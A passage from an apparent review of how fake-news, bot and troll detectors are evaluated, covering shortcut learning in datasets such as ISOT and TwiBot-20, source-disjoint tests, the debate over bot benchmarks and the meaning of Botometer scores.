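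Measured prevalence also depends heavily on definitions. TikTok's figure rises from 25% to 43% if it includes abusive posts and posts that support a misleading narrative without stating a falsehood. Xiao and Mayer cite a study by Bozarth and colleagues of news from the 2016 US election, in which the apparent prevalence of misinformation ranged from 2% to 40% depending on the reference list of websites. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 28% at the low end and 93% at the high end. It therefore makes sense to report precision over a range of plausible prevalences, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends.

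Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. It took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These totals are a poor measure of prevalence, because they count removals over three months and Meta often catches fake accounts within minutes of their creation. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, they also exclude the millions of attempts to create accounts that it blocks every day. Meta counts a personal profile made for a business or a pet as a fake account, so its estimates don't measure the share of bots.

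Chen and Freire ran Botometer on the 39,230 accounts in their Twitter collection. It classified 1.9% of them as bots at a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.14% at 0.8. A detector's estimate of how common bots are can therefore depend heavily on the threshold chosen.

A prevalence estimate can change when the review process changes, even with a fixed definition and full access to the data. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work.

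## What does a fake-news classifier with 99% accuracy learn?

A classifier trained on ISOT, the dataset behind some of the highest published scores, mostly learns to tell Reuters articles from those of other publishers. The articles labeled fake come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable, so the labels record who published an article.

Researchers still test fake-news detectors on ISOT, for example in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026). *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures media literacy in language models, uses the same articles as examples of more and less trustworthy sources, which is a more accurate description of the labels.

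### Leaks in the ISOT dataset

Verma searched ISOT for leakage, which is information in a dataset that gives away the label but would not be available in use. The audit found three leaks:

- **Topic labels.** Each article has a "subject" field. Genuine articles are always "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones always have one of six other values, such as "left-news". A classifier that saw only this field, and none of the text, reached an F1 of 1.000.
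- **The agency's name.** The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- **Duplicates.** Under an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training part.

A study that left the subject field in its data would measure nothing about the text. The other two leaks, the duplicates and the agency's name, matter less than one might expect. Verma's logistic regression, using only titles and article text, had an F1 of 0.994. This fell to 0.987 without the duplicates, 0.989 without the agency's name, and 0.981 without either. Most of the high score must therefore come from something else.

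### House style

Verma's explanation is that the classifier relies on house style, the wording and layout habits a publisher's articles share. House style is a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but has no bearing on what the classifier is supposed to detect.

The words with the largest coefficients support this. The strongest predictors of "genuine" include "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", all typical of agency reports. The strongest predictors of "fake" include "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from how websites present and illustrate their stories and, like the agency words, have nothing to do with whether a story is true.

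There are so many of these cues that removing the strongest has little effect. After Verma removed the 100 single words with the largest coefficients, F1 was still 0.960, and after 1,000 it was 0.926. Training on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set, gave an F1 of 0.933, and titles alone gave 0.927. A task that required judging facts would hardly be this easy to learn from a few hundred examples.

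Subject matter probably helps the classifier too. Nearly half of the Reuters articles are world news, while only 778 of the 23,481 fake articles are filed under a foreign region (the Middle East).

### A test on different topics

To see how well these cues carry over, Verma trained classifiers on some topics and tested them on others. The training data combined Reuters' political news with three of the six fake categories, and the test data combined Reuters' world news with the other three. The table compares the results with those from the random split, for the best of four linear models and for DistilBERT, the small language model.

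| | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of fakes | 46% | 12% | 46% | 12% |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with prevalence matched | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Precision | 99.3% | 70.1% | over 99.9% | 14.9% |
| Recall | 98.8% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| False-positive rate (derived) | 0.6% | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 77% |
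| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

The false-positive rates can be calculated from Verma's other figures. On the random split, the linear model flagged 24 of 4,186 genuine articles, or 0.6%. The new-topic test had 11,024 articles, of which about 1,312 were fake and 9,712 genuine. At a recall of 95.0%, the model correctly flagged about 1,246 fake articles. If those were 70.1% of all its flags, it raised about 1,777 flags, of which about 531 were false alarms, or 5.5% of the genuine articles.

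Most of the linear model's fall in F1 came from a nearly tenfold rise in the false-positive rate on data where genuine articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one. Verma attributes most of the fall to the lower prevalence and a badly placed threshold, because F1 recovers to 0.943 when fakes again make up 46% of the test. But with its original recall and false-positive rate, the model would have had an F1 of about 0.97 at 12% prevalence, so lower prevalence alone would have reduced F1 only slightly. Verma's time-ordered test on ISOT fits this estimate. Fakes made up 11% of that test, the false-positive rate was still only about 0.4%, and F1 was 0.977.

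Verma also wrongly calls average precision, which is nearly the same measure as the precision-recall AUC, immune to changes in prevalence, and so treats its fall from 0.9995 to 0.9475 as purely a loss of ability to tell the classes apart. Average precision does depend on prevalence. A random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence, and Verma gives exactly that figure, 0.119, for the new-topic test. ROC-AUC is the safer comparison, and it fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987. Even so, the share of fake–genuine pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose about 25-fold, from 0.05% to 1.3%.

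DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but far worse on new topics, where it flagged about 77% of the genuine articles as fake. Much of this was due to the threshold, since the model still ranked most fake articles above most genuine ones, and the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.802. But finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which someone running a detector on breaking news wouldn't have.

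The training data gave no sign of the poor test result. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation part, which came from the same topics as the training part. Over five training runs with different random seeds, its F1 averaged 0.9999 in validation and 0.26 in testing. A researcher who chose between the two models by validation score would have picked the one that did worse on the test data.

This was also a fairly easy test, because the genuine articles came from Reuters in both parts. If DistilBERT had learned Reuters' general house style, it should have recognised Reuters' world news. It probably relied on something narrower, such as phrases common in reports from Washington.

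### Tests on other data

Verma also trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR's short political statements, with the six grades merged into two. ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance. Labeling every statement true would have been correct 56% of the time, and all the models were less accurate than that.

This result is less decisive than Verma suggests. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles average 415, so the test changed the length and type of text along with the source, as Verma acknowledges. Many of the statements also can't be judged from their text alone. A classifier that had learned something useful about articles might still fail on LIAR's statements.

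Xiao and Mayer took a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had published in 2021 and reproduced its accuracy of 0.995 on ISOT. In May 2023 they collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, on politics, economics, science and entertainment, and tested the classifier on excerpts of 100 to 300 words. Its accuracy was 0.73 on the Reuters articles and 0.67 on those from the *Times*. Since Xiao and Mayer treated all the articles as true, the classifier must have labeled more than a quarter of the Reuters articles fake, even though every genuine article in its training data came from Reuters.

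The gap between the two outlets was not statistically significant, so these accuracies do not show that the classifier favoured Reuters. The drop from 0.995 is much too large to be chance, but it could have several causes, because the new articles were published about six years later and were shorter and more varied in topic.

Next they falsified half of the articles from each outlet by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style and tone. Accuracy fell to 0.51 for Reuters and 0.49 for the *Times*, as expected of a classifier that doesn't use the facts in an article. Such a classifier gives an article the same label before and after the edits, so when half of the articles are false it is right about half of the time, whatever labels it gives.

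It is unfair to blame this network for missing a changed statistic, because a human reader with no other source could not reliably catch it either. But the test does show that the classifier would accept a false story written in a reputable outlet's style about as readily as a true one.

The network did no better on FA-KES, a set of 804 true and false articles about the Syrian war. Its accuracy there was 0.521, slightly lower than it would have got by labeling every article true.

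### Shortcuts in other datasets

Datasets with other kinds of labels have their own shortcuts. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on only the titles in FakeNewsNet, and it was about 78% accurate. A BERT-based model that also used the article text reached only 81%. The words most predictive of the "fake" label were mostly celebrities' names, such as "brad" and "pitt". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to which stories fact-checking sites choose. The fake stories these sites cover often have clickbait titles about celebrities, while the genuine ones have calmer titles on more varied subjects.

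On Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, a simple classifier based on word counts was 86.9% accurate, while the published model, which uses the large language model BERT, was 86.4%. The labels therefore probably depend more on vocabulary than on anything that requires understanding the text.

Some researchers avoid publishers' labels by paying people to write false stories or by editing true ones. According to *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024), this creates another shortcut, because a classifier can learn to tell the editors' style from the original authors'.

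### What happens with unseen publishers?

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on recognising publishers is to use a source-disjoint split, in which no publisher appears in both the training and test data. Three research groups have compared such splits with ordinary ones. All three took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, so their tests measure how well a classifier predicts an outlet's rating from its articles.

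*Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification* (Bozarth and Budak, 2020) tested five published classifiers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on articles from 2018. Verhoeven and colleagues used DeBERTa, a later model in the same family, on 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers.

| Source | Classifier | Measure | Same publishers | Unseen publishers |
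|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bozarth and Budak | words and two-word phrases | ROC-AUC | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Bozarth and Budak | style and tone only (different dataset) | ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Zhou and colleagues | logistic regression, titles | accuracy | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa, titles | accuracy | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa, titles and articles | accuracy | 96.9% | 80.4% |
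| Verhoeven and colleagues | DeBERTa, articles | Matthews correlation | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Every classifier got worse, but all of them stayed above chance (50% for the accuracies here).

Deleting publishers' names does not solve the problem. Bozarth and Budak had already removed 4,100 words and phrases that named news sites. They suspect that less obvious habits of style remained, such as the *New York Times*'s custom of calling the US president "Mr."

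Zhou and colleagues also measured how well RoBERTa can memorise publishers. They went back to the random split and shuffled the reliability labels among the sites, so that all articles from a site still had the same label but the label no longer indicated reliability. A model can do well on such data only by recognising where an article came from. RoBERTa was 95.0% accurate, compared with 96.9% with the real labels, which proves that it can memorise publishers. The test doesn't show whether it does so when trained on the real labels, but the drop of more than 16 points on unseen publishers suggests that it relies heavily on recognising them.

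Zhou and colleagues repeated the source-disjoint test five times with different sites held out. Accuracy averaged 80.4% but ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The model did better on sites that resembled a training site with the same label. The researchers expect newly created unreliable sites to differ from older ones, so accuracy on these could be near the bottom of the range.

Verhoeven and colleagues found a smaller loss on unseen publishers than they had expected, and they think the variety of their data is one reason. To test this, they kept only the most prolific publisher in each reliability category, which still left hundreds of thousands of training articles. The gap between seen and unseen publishers then grew from about 0.1 to 0.5 on average. ISOT resembles this reduced dataset because all its genuine articles come from one source, so its scores probably greatly overstate performance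 on unseen publishers.

They also trained the same kind of model to name the publisher of each article. It did poorly, with a Matthews correlation of 0.18, and they conclude that recognising publishers can't fully explain how well their classifier predicts reliability. This is reasonable evidence that a classifier trained on many publishers learns something more general. However, a classifier doesn't need to pick one publisher out of hundreds to use a shortcut. It only needs to recognise that an article resembles those of a group of similar sites, which is easier. Their model was also less able to memorise, because they kept most of its parameters fixed during training.

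### Are style and source legitimate evidence?

There is arguably nothing wrong with judging an article by its style or source. People do it too, and an outlet that has often published false stories is more likely to do so again.

Some evidence supports this. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from publishers of different kinds and judged 30 likely or almost certainly not credible. Of those, 26 came from publishers rated as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The style-only classifier that Bozarth and Budak tested performed only slightly worse on unseen publishers. Zhou and colleagues also got better results by combining RoBERTa's predictions for all of a site's articles. They classified 85% of unseen sites correctly, although giving every site the more common label would have been right for 69%.

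Newer language models also use reputation. Verhoeven and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025 on part of their data, without training them on the labels. DeepSeek's model reached a Matthews correlation of 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the fine-tuned classifier. The models' written reasoning often included prior information about the reliability of the publishers and people quoted in an article. This is sensible, but it means the results may not carry over to sources that were not in the models' training data.

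The argument for using a classifier is weakest for publishers that somebody has already rated. Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform can keep a list of unreliable sites and block their articles. A list takes fewer resources than a classifier and is easier to inspect and correct. A classifier is needed only for sites with few or no rated articles, and those are the hardest cases. RoBERTa was less accurate on sites with fewer than 100 articles, a group that includes every new site.

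Tests that label articles by their outlet's rating also count some mistakes as correct answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and closely resembled the BBC's coverage, but the dataset labels it unreliable because Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting. A classifier that flagged the report as unreliable would be scored as correct. The source-disjoint tests have the same problem because they use the same kind of labels.

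Finally, classifiers misjudge some publishers more often than others. In Bozarth and Budak's tests on election news, all five classifiers wrongly flagged articles from credible right-leaning sites more often than those from credible left-leaning sites, and four of the five wrongly flagged articles from small credible sites more often than those from large ones. The classifier with the highest F1 (0.42), which used only data on who had shared an article, had a false-positive rate 40 percentage points higher for right-leaning sites. The style-only classifier had a gap of 10 points and an F1 of 0.39, so choosing it would have removed most of the difference while lowering F1 by 0.03.

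Bozarth and Budak offer two possible explanations. There were few left-leaning fake-news sites to train on, so a classifier could have learned to treat signs of right-wing politics as signs of fake news. Some of the right-leaning sites with good ratings may also have repeated false claims, in which case the error lies partly in the labels. Verhoeven and colleagues found a related weakness in their model, whose Matthews correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when they trained it on left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested it on right-leaning ones.

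## What separates bots from humans in the benchmark datasets?

In several widely used datasets, the bots and humans differ mainly in how researchers found them. Researchers look where they expect to find bots or humans, and accounts from the same place tend to have other things in common. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, traced the effects in 11 Twitter datasets. They found 58 papers that had used at least one of these datasets.

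### How researchers collect and label accounts

To attract bots for the caverlee-2011 dataset, researchers ran decoy accounts, or honeypots, on Twitter for about eight months from December 2009. A honeypot has no real user and does very little, so researchers assume that the accounts interacting with it are malicious. Other teams bought fake followers from online sellers or collected accounts from known spam campaigns, such as one that posted links to products on Amazon.

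The human accounts in these datasets often come from a different source than the bots. The cresci-2015 dataset includes people who followed an account named @TheFakeProject and passed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. The celebrity-2019 dataset consists of verified celebrities, who are not typical users.

Labelling by hand lets researchers take both classes from one pool of accounts, but it has its own problems. TwiBot-20 collected accounts by starting from well-known users and following their connections, then used crowdworkers to label them. It discarded accounts on which the crowdworkers disagreed too much, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. It also automatically labelled every verified account as human. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are biased towards seeing an account as a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

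Feng and colleagues extended experts' labels to the million accounts in TwiBot-22 by weak supervision, which combines many unreliable labels into a more reliable one:

1. Five experts judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen accounts. The team kept 200 of these for testing.
2. Eight hand-written rules labelled accounts by features such as spam keywords and verification. Seven classifiers, trained on the other 800 expert-labelled accounts, made their own predictions.
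3. The team discarded the 40% of each classifier's predictions that were least certain.
4. A program called Snorkel estimated how reliable the rules and classifiers were and combined their outputs into a probability for each account.
5. A neural network trained on these probabilities assigned the final labels.

These labels were 90.5% accurate on the 200 test accounts, so their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%. A detector that uses verification may score well partly because it has learned one of the rules used to assign the labels.

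### Classifiers that ask one question

To test how hard the datasets are, Hays and colleagues trained decision trees that classify an account using at most four yes-or-no questions. They gave each tree only the kinds of information that the best published detector for that dataset had used. On most of the datasets, the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best published result.

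On cresci-2017, classifying accounts as human if they had tweeted the word "earthquake", and as bots otherwise, gave an accuracy of 0.98. The dataset's creators had described the human accounts as a random sample of users who had answered a question in ordinary language. Hays and colleagues looked up several of them and found that each had tweeted the word and then received an automated reply asking for more information. The creators later confirmed that the accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through social media. Removing the word "earthquake" would not fix the dataset, because a different single test worked about as well.

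A decision tree that used only an account's verification status reached an accuracy of 0.82 on TwiBot-20, compared with 0.87 for the best published detector. The tree's balanced accuracy was 0.80, so if almost none of the bots were verified, about 60% of the humans must have been. Very few Twitter users were verified at the time, so the same rule would have labeled nearly everyone on the live platform a bot.

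In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date is one of the most useful features. Hays and colleagues suggest this is because spam accounts don't last long. Few of those caught by the honeypots were created more than a month before collection began.

The largest gap between a tree and the best published detector was on rtbust-2019, where the tree was 22 points less accurate. The better detector used the time between an account's retweets, data that Hays and colleagues didn't have. But the dataset's creators had identified the bots by their suspicious retweet timing, so the gap is weak evidence that the detector had learned something general about bots.

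A successful decision tree proves that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a particular detector uses the shortcut or relies on it alone. A neural network that reads all of an account's tweets could have learned to recognize tweets about earthquakes as well as useful signs of automation. To find out, researchers have to test it on accounts collected in a different way.

### Tests on unseen bots

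Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) had already proposed such a test, called leave-one-botnet-out, in *LOBO*. A botnet is a group of accounts that one operator creates and controls. The researchers collected about 20 classes of bots, with over 1.5 million accounts in total. One class tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels, and another posted a few links just after the accounts were created and then stopped tweeting. To find humans, the researchers started from one real user and collected accounts up to four connections away, assuming that people seldom follow bots.

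A classifier trained on all these classes was over 97% accurate. The researchers then removed one class at a time from the training data and tested whether the classifier could still detect it. For some classes, it detected less than 1% of the bots. (Botometer's results also depended heavily on the class. It gave a score above 0.5 to 2.75% of the bots that fell silent, but to over 95% of the purchased followers.)

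Hays and colleagues ran a similar test with whole datasets. They trained a random forest on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. The forest used only the number of followers, accounts followed and tweets for each account and, where available, the number of lists that included it. The table shows these results alongside those for the simple trees. It omits an eleventh dataset, pan-2019, which reuses accounts from several of the others.

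| Dataset | Where the accounts came from | Questions in the tree | Accuracy of the tree | Balanced accuracy of the forest when the dataset was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | honeypots | up to 2 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | a crawl of Twitter, with accounts that tweeted known malicious links as bots | up to 4 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| cresci-2015 | purchased followers, people who passed a CAPTCHA, users of an Italian election hashtag | up to 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
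| cresci-2017 | purchased followers, spammers, people who tweeted about earthquakes | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | Twitter's live stream | up to 3 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| midterm-18 | users of US election hashtags | 1 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | accounts that tweeted a lot about stocks | up to 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | retweeters of Italian tweets | up to 4 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| feedback-2019 | accounts that Botometer's users reported as misclassified | up to 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
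| TwiBot-20 | a crawl starting from well-known users | 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

On seven of the ten datasets, balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.62, not far above chance. On the other three, it was between 0.77 and 0.84. Hays and colleagues attribute the higher scores to datasets sharing accounts or having similar collection methods. For example, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 contain the same purchased followers.

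Comparing the forests with the trees somewhat overstates the loss from changing datasets. With so few features, the forests' balanced accuracy was only 0.71 to 0.83 even on accounts from the datasets they had trained on. It fell by 14 to 26 points on the seven datasets with poor results, while the two scores in the table differ by 18 to 34 points.

The result for yang-2013 is the most worrying for using a detector on a live platform, because 10,000 of the dataset's 11,000 accounts are human. The forest had an accuracy of 0.32 and a balanced accuracy of 0.62 there, which implies that it caught nearly all the bots but also flagged about 75% of the humans.

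When Hays and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, balanced accuracy sometimes fell well below 0.5. This can happen if the bots are much more active than the humans in one dataset and much less active in another.

### Is the criticism fair to bot detectors?

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang and colleagues argue that Hays and colleagues drew overly broad conclusions. Cresci's group includes creators of the two cresci datasets and of Botometer, so it knows the material well. A later version of the reply appeared in *Social Science Computer Review* in 2025.

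One objection is that the simple trees benefit from leakage. Verification status helped determine the labels in TwiBot-20, so a tree that uses it has an advantage it wouldn't have with unknown bots. Cresci and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare a tree fitted to one dataset with a detector designed for many kinds of bots.

This doesn't refute the main finding, because the leak is what Hays and colleagues set out to expose. They say the trees are not meant to be useful detectors, and the published detectors had access to the same kinds of information. Cresci and colleagues accept that such trees can reveal biases in a dataset, but they are right that the comparison can't show how well a general-purpose detector works elsewhere. Because a tree with one question scores 82% on TwiBot-20, a detector's 87% there is weak evidence that it can recognise bots, though this doesn't show that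 the detector fails to.

Cresci and colleagues also point out that many of the datasets are old, and that the accounts in them are often several years older than the datasets themselves. Researchers still use these datasets, which is another reason to distrust the published scores. *RoGBot* (2025) tests a new detector on cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and pan-2019, and presents pan-2019 as a more recent and realistic addition. According to Hays and colleagues, pan-2019 draws on accounts from both of the other datasets and from caverlee-2011, so the three tests are not independent. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, describes dataset development as somewhat neglected compared with work on algorithms.

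A stronger objection is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised methods, which learn from labelled accounts. Other methods look for groups of accounts that behave alike, for instance by retweeting the same posts at the same times. Methods that don't train on labels can't learn a shortcut from them, so the leave-one-out results don't apply to those methods.

However, there is little evidence here that these methods do better. Feng and colleagues re-implemented one from Cresci's group, which represents each account's actions as a sequence and looks for accounts with similar sequences. Their version was 33.5% accurate on cresci-2017, where calling every account a bot would have been 76% accurate. A score that low may mean that their re-implementation was faulty, so it is weak evidence about the method itself.

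One objection is that accounts in a botnet naturally resemble one another because they have the same operator and purpose. Cresci and colleagues conclude that much of the bias in the datasets comes from the nature of bots and not from careless collection. They add that nobody can build a complete dataset, because that would require a random sample of all bots, including those that have escaped detection.

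Both points seem right, but the second makes high benchmark scores even less informative. If a dataset can only contain botnets that somebody has already found, a test on it can't measure how well a detector finds the others.

The humans in these datasets are also odd in ways that botnets don't explain. The earthquake question separates bots from humans in cresci-2017 because of where researchers found the humans, and the verification question does so in TwiBot-20 because so many of the humans were verified. Hays and colleagues also trained a decision tree to tell which of six datasets a human account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing.

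Better data collection could reduce this part of the problem. The gilani-2017 dataset contains bots and humans that both came from Twitter's live stream, although it includes only accounts within certain ranges of follower numbers. The simple tree was 77% accurate on it, its second-lowest result, which suggests that this dataset contains fewer shortcuts than most.

Cresci and colleagues also accuse their critics of ignoring earlier work and suggesting that the field considers bot detection solved. This is hard to reconcile with the final version of the paper by Hays and colleagues, which cites several earlier studies of poor generalisation and states that researchers do not consider the problem solved.

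### Attempts to build detectors that generalise

Researchers had worked on the problem for years before this dispute. Echeverría and colleagues found that, for some botnets, adding a few of the botnet's accounts to the training data was enough to detect the rest. This only helps once somebody has discovered the botnet.

Yang and colleagues, who built the 20-feature profile detector, found that a detector trained on a well-chosen subset of the available datasets could generalise better than one trained on all of them. Adding more data doesn't necessarily help if the datasets contain contradictory patterns.

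*Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* trains a separate classifier for each type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers, and combines their outputs. Hays and colleagues question whether the data are good enough for this. They found that a decision tree with one question could tell two datasets of fake followers apart with 97% accuracy, and that a tree with up to four questions could usually tell which of seven datasets a spammer came from. A classifier for fake followers may therefore learn to recognise accounts sold by particular sellers. Their test doesn't prove that it would fail on accounts from other sellers, though. Two batches of fake followers could be easy to tell apart because they were created in different years, and still differ from humans in the same way.

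Graph detectors vary in how well they generalise. Feng and colleagues divided TwiBot-22 into ten communities, trained detectors on one and tested them on another. BotRGCN had the highest average accuracy, 3.66 points above the next best detector. But GAT, another graph detector, did worse in this test than the classifier of Echeverría and colleagues, even though it was 3.8 points more accurate on TwiBot-22 as a whole.

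*Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) reports the same kind of weakness in supervised graph detectors across ten communities in another dataset, MGTAB. Its method improved average accuracy by only 1.71%. Tests across communities are also easier than tests on a new dataset, because the same researchers collected and labelled all the communities.

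In a harder test, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained on 13 older datasets and tested on two newer ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023 (whose bots use language models). Their system turns each profile into a text description and has a large language model summarise the account's posts. It then trains a smaller language model to separate bots from humans, penalising it for retaining information that reveals which dataset an account came from.

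The system was 96.4% accurate on Fox-2023 and 79.8% on TwiBot-20, far better than many older methods in the same test. For example, five graph detectors trained on cresci-2015 averaged 56% to 70% on TwiBot-20. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the same detectors reached 77% to 87% when trained on TwiBot-20. Asking an existing language model to classify the accounts also worked badly. GPT-5.4-nano was 47.5% accurate on TwiBot-20 and DeepSeek-V3.2 was 57.4%, about what one would get by calling every account a bot.

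This is real progress on the cross-dataset test, but the reason for it is less clear. The two training techniques meant to improve generalisation added less than three points on TwiBot-20, where the system reached 77.1% without them. The older graph detectors had trained on a single dataset, so part of the new system's lead over them probably comes from training on 12 more.

The 79.8% result on TwiBot-20 is also lower than the 82% that Hays and colleagues got using only whether an account was verified. Qiao and colleagues give verification as an example of profile information, and their training data include two datasets made up of verified accounts. If their system had access to this feature, it could have learned to rely on it in the older datasets and then done the same on TwiBot-20. A test without the feature would show how much of the 79.8% depends on it.

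### A troll detector that depends on known trolls

Troll detectors similarly depend on the examples that researchers start with. Xiao and Mayer examined TrollMagnifier, which Saeed and colleagues published in 2022 to find trolls on Reddit. Saeed's team trained it on ordinary accounts and on Russian troll accounts that Reddit had identified.

The classifier's creators supplied their code and processed data, and Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results. But the data contained only six features per account, all counts of how often the account had interacted with known trolls or posted under the same titles. There were no timestamps, so the classifier couldn't detect accounts acting at the same time, although the original paper had strongly implied that it would use coordinated behaviour. The account names were also missing, so Xiao and Mayer couldn't check whether the accounts it flagged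 looked like trolls.

Only one of the six features, the number of comments an account had left on posts where known trolls had also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6. Most of the others did no better than chance. Weak features can work well together, so the classifier as a whole may still have been accurate. But these results suggest that it relied heavily on a behaviour many ordinary users share, since anyone who comments on popular posts is likely to end up in the same discussions as a troll.

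Xiao and Mayer suggest that people might do the job as well by hand, but they didn't test this. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that TrollMagnifier also needs a new list of known trolls for each task.

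## How often is an account flagged as a bot really automated?

Botometer is the most widely used public bot detector, but people probably ran most of the Twitter accounts it flagged as bots. Across four checks, inspectors found automation in only 6 of 327 flagged accounts. In a fifth check, on tweets about COVID-19, inspectors judged about 73% of the flagged accounts to be bots, but also most of the unflagged ones.

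### What does a Botometer score mean?

Indiana University launched Botometer in 2014. *Botometer 101*, a tutorial by three of the tool's makers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), reports that Botometer had handled more than half a billion queries by early 2022. Version 4 had an ROC-AUC of 0.99 in tests on its own labelled datasets.

Botometer's raw score is the share of its decision trees that classify an account as a bot. The score can rank accounts but is not a probability, although many users read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the account is a bot. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes two attempts to fix this in version 3, released in May 2018.

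One change was to recalibrate the scores so that about 70% of the training accounts with a score of 0.7 were bots. This kept the accounts in the same order but spread out their scores, most of which had been near the middle of the range. Since roughly half of the training accounts were bots, the new scores would be too high for a population with fewer bots.

The other was the "complete automation probability", which uses Bayes' theorem to take account of prevalence:

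probability of being a bot = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

Here *p* is the assumed share of accounts that are bots, *b* is how common the account's score is among known bots, and *h* is how common it is among known humans. Botometer used a *p* of 0.15. With that value, an account whose score is four times as common among bots as among humans has a 41% probability of being a bot. If *p* were 0.5, the probability would be 80%.

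The 15% comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, where Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They used an earlier version of Botometer, so the tool's probabilities depend partly on its own previous output.

Even the makers confuse two kinds of error in their tutorial. In their example, 90% of the accounts with raw scores above 0.96 are bots, and they call the remaining 10% the "false positive rate". That 10% is the share of flagged accounts that are human. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that are wrongly flagged, which would be below 2% if 15% of all accounts were bots.

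### From scores to headlines

Researchers typically ran the accounts that had tweeted about a topic through Botometer and reported the share scoring above some threshold as the share of bots. The threshold varied between studies. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 in a 2018 study, which reported that bots posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Keller and Klinger (2019) used 0.76 in *Social bots in election campaigns* and reported that bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties during the 2017 campaign.

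The choice of threshold can reverse a result. *Botometer 101* compares tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's shares. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets at 0.7. This happened because many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

*Bot, or not?* (Keller, Klinger and others, 2021) applied the classifiers Botometer and Tweetbotornot, along with a simple rule for "heavy automation", to 122,884 accounts in five political discussions. The estimated share of bots depended strongly on the method.

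### Tests on known humans and bots

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, tested Botometer on accounts whose owners were known. It gave 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019.

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had added these accounts to the training data. Version 3, released between the two tests, could also explain the drop, since it changed the scores and added 5,970 celebrities' accounts as examples of humans. Botometer still misclassified many accounts in other groups in May 2019. It flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and it missed 60.7% of the bots listed on Botwiki, a site that collects openly declared bots.

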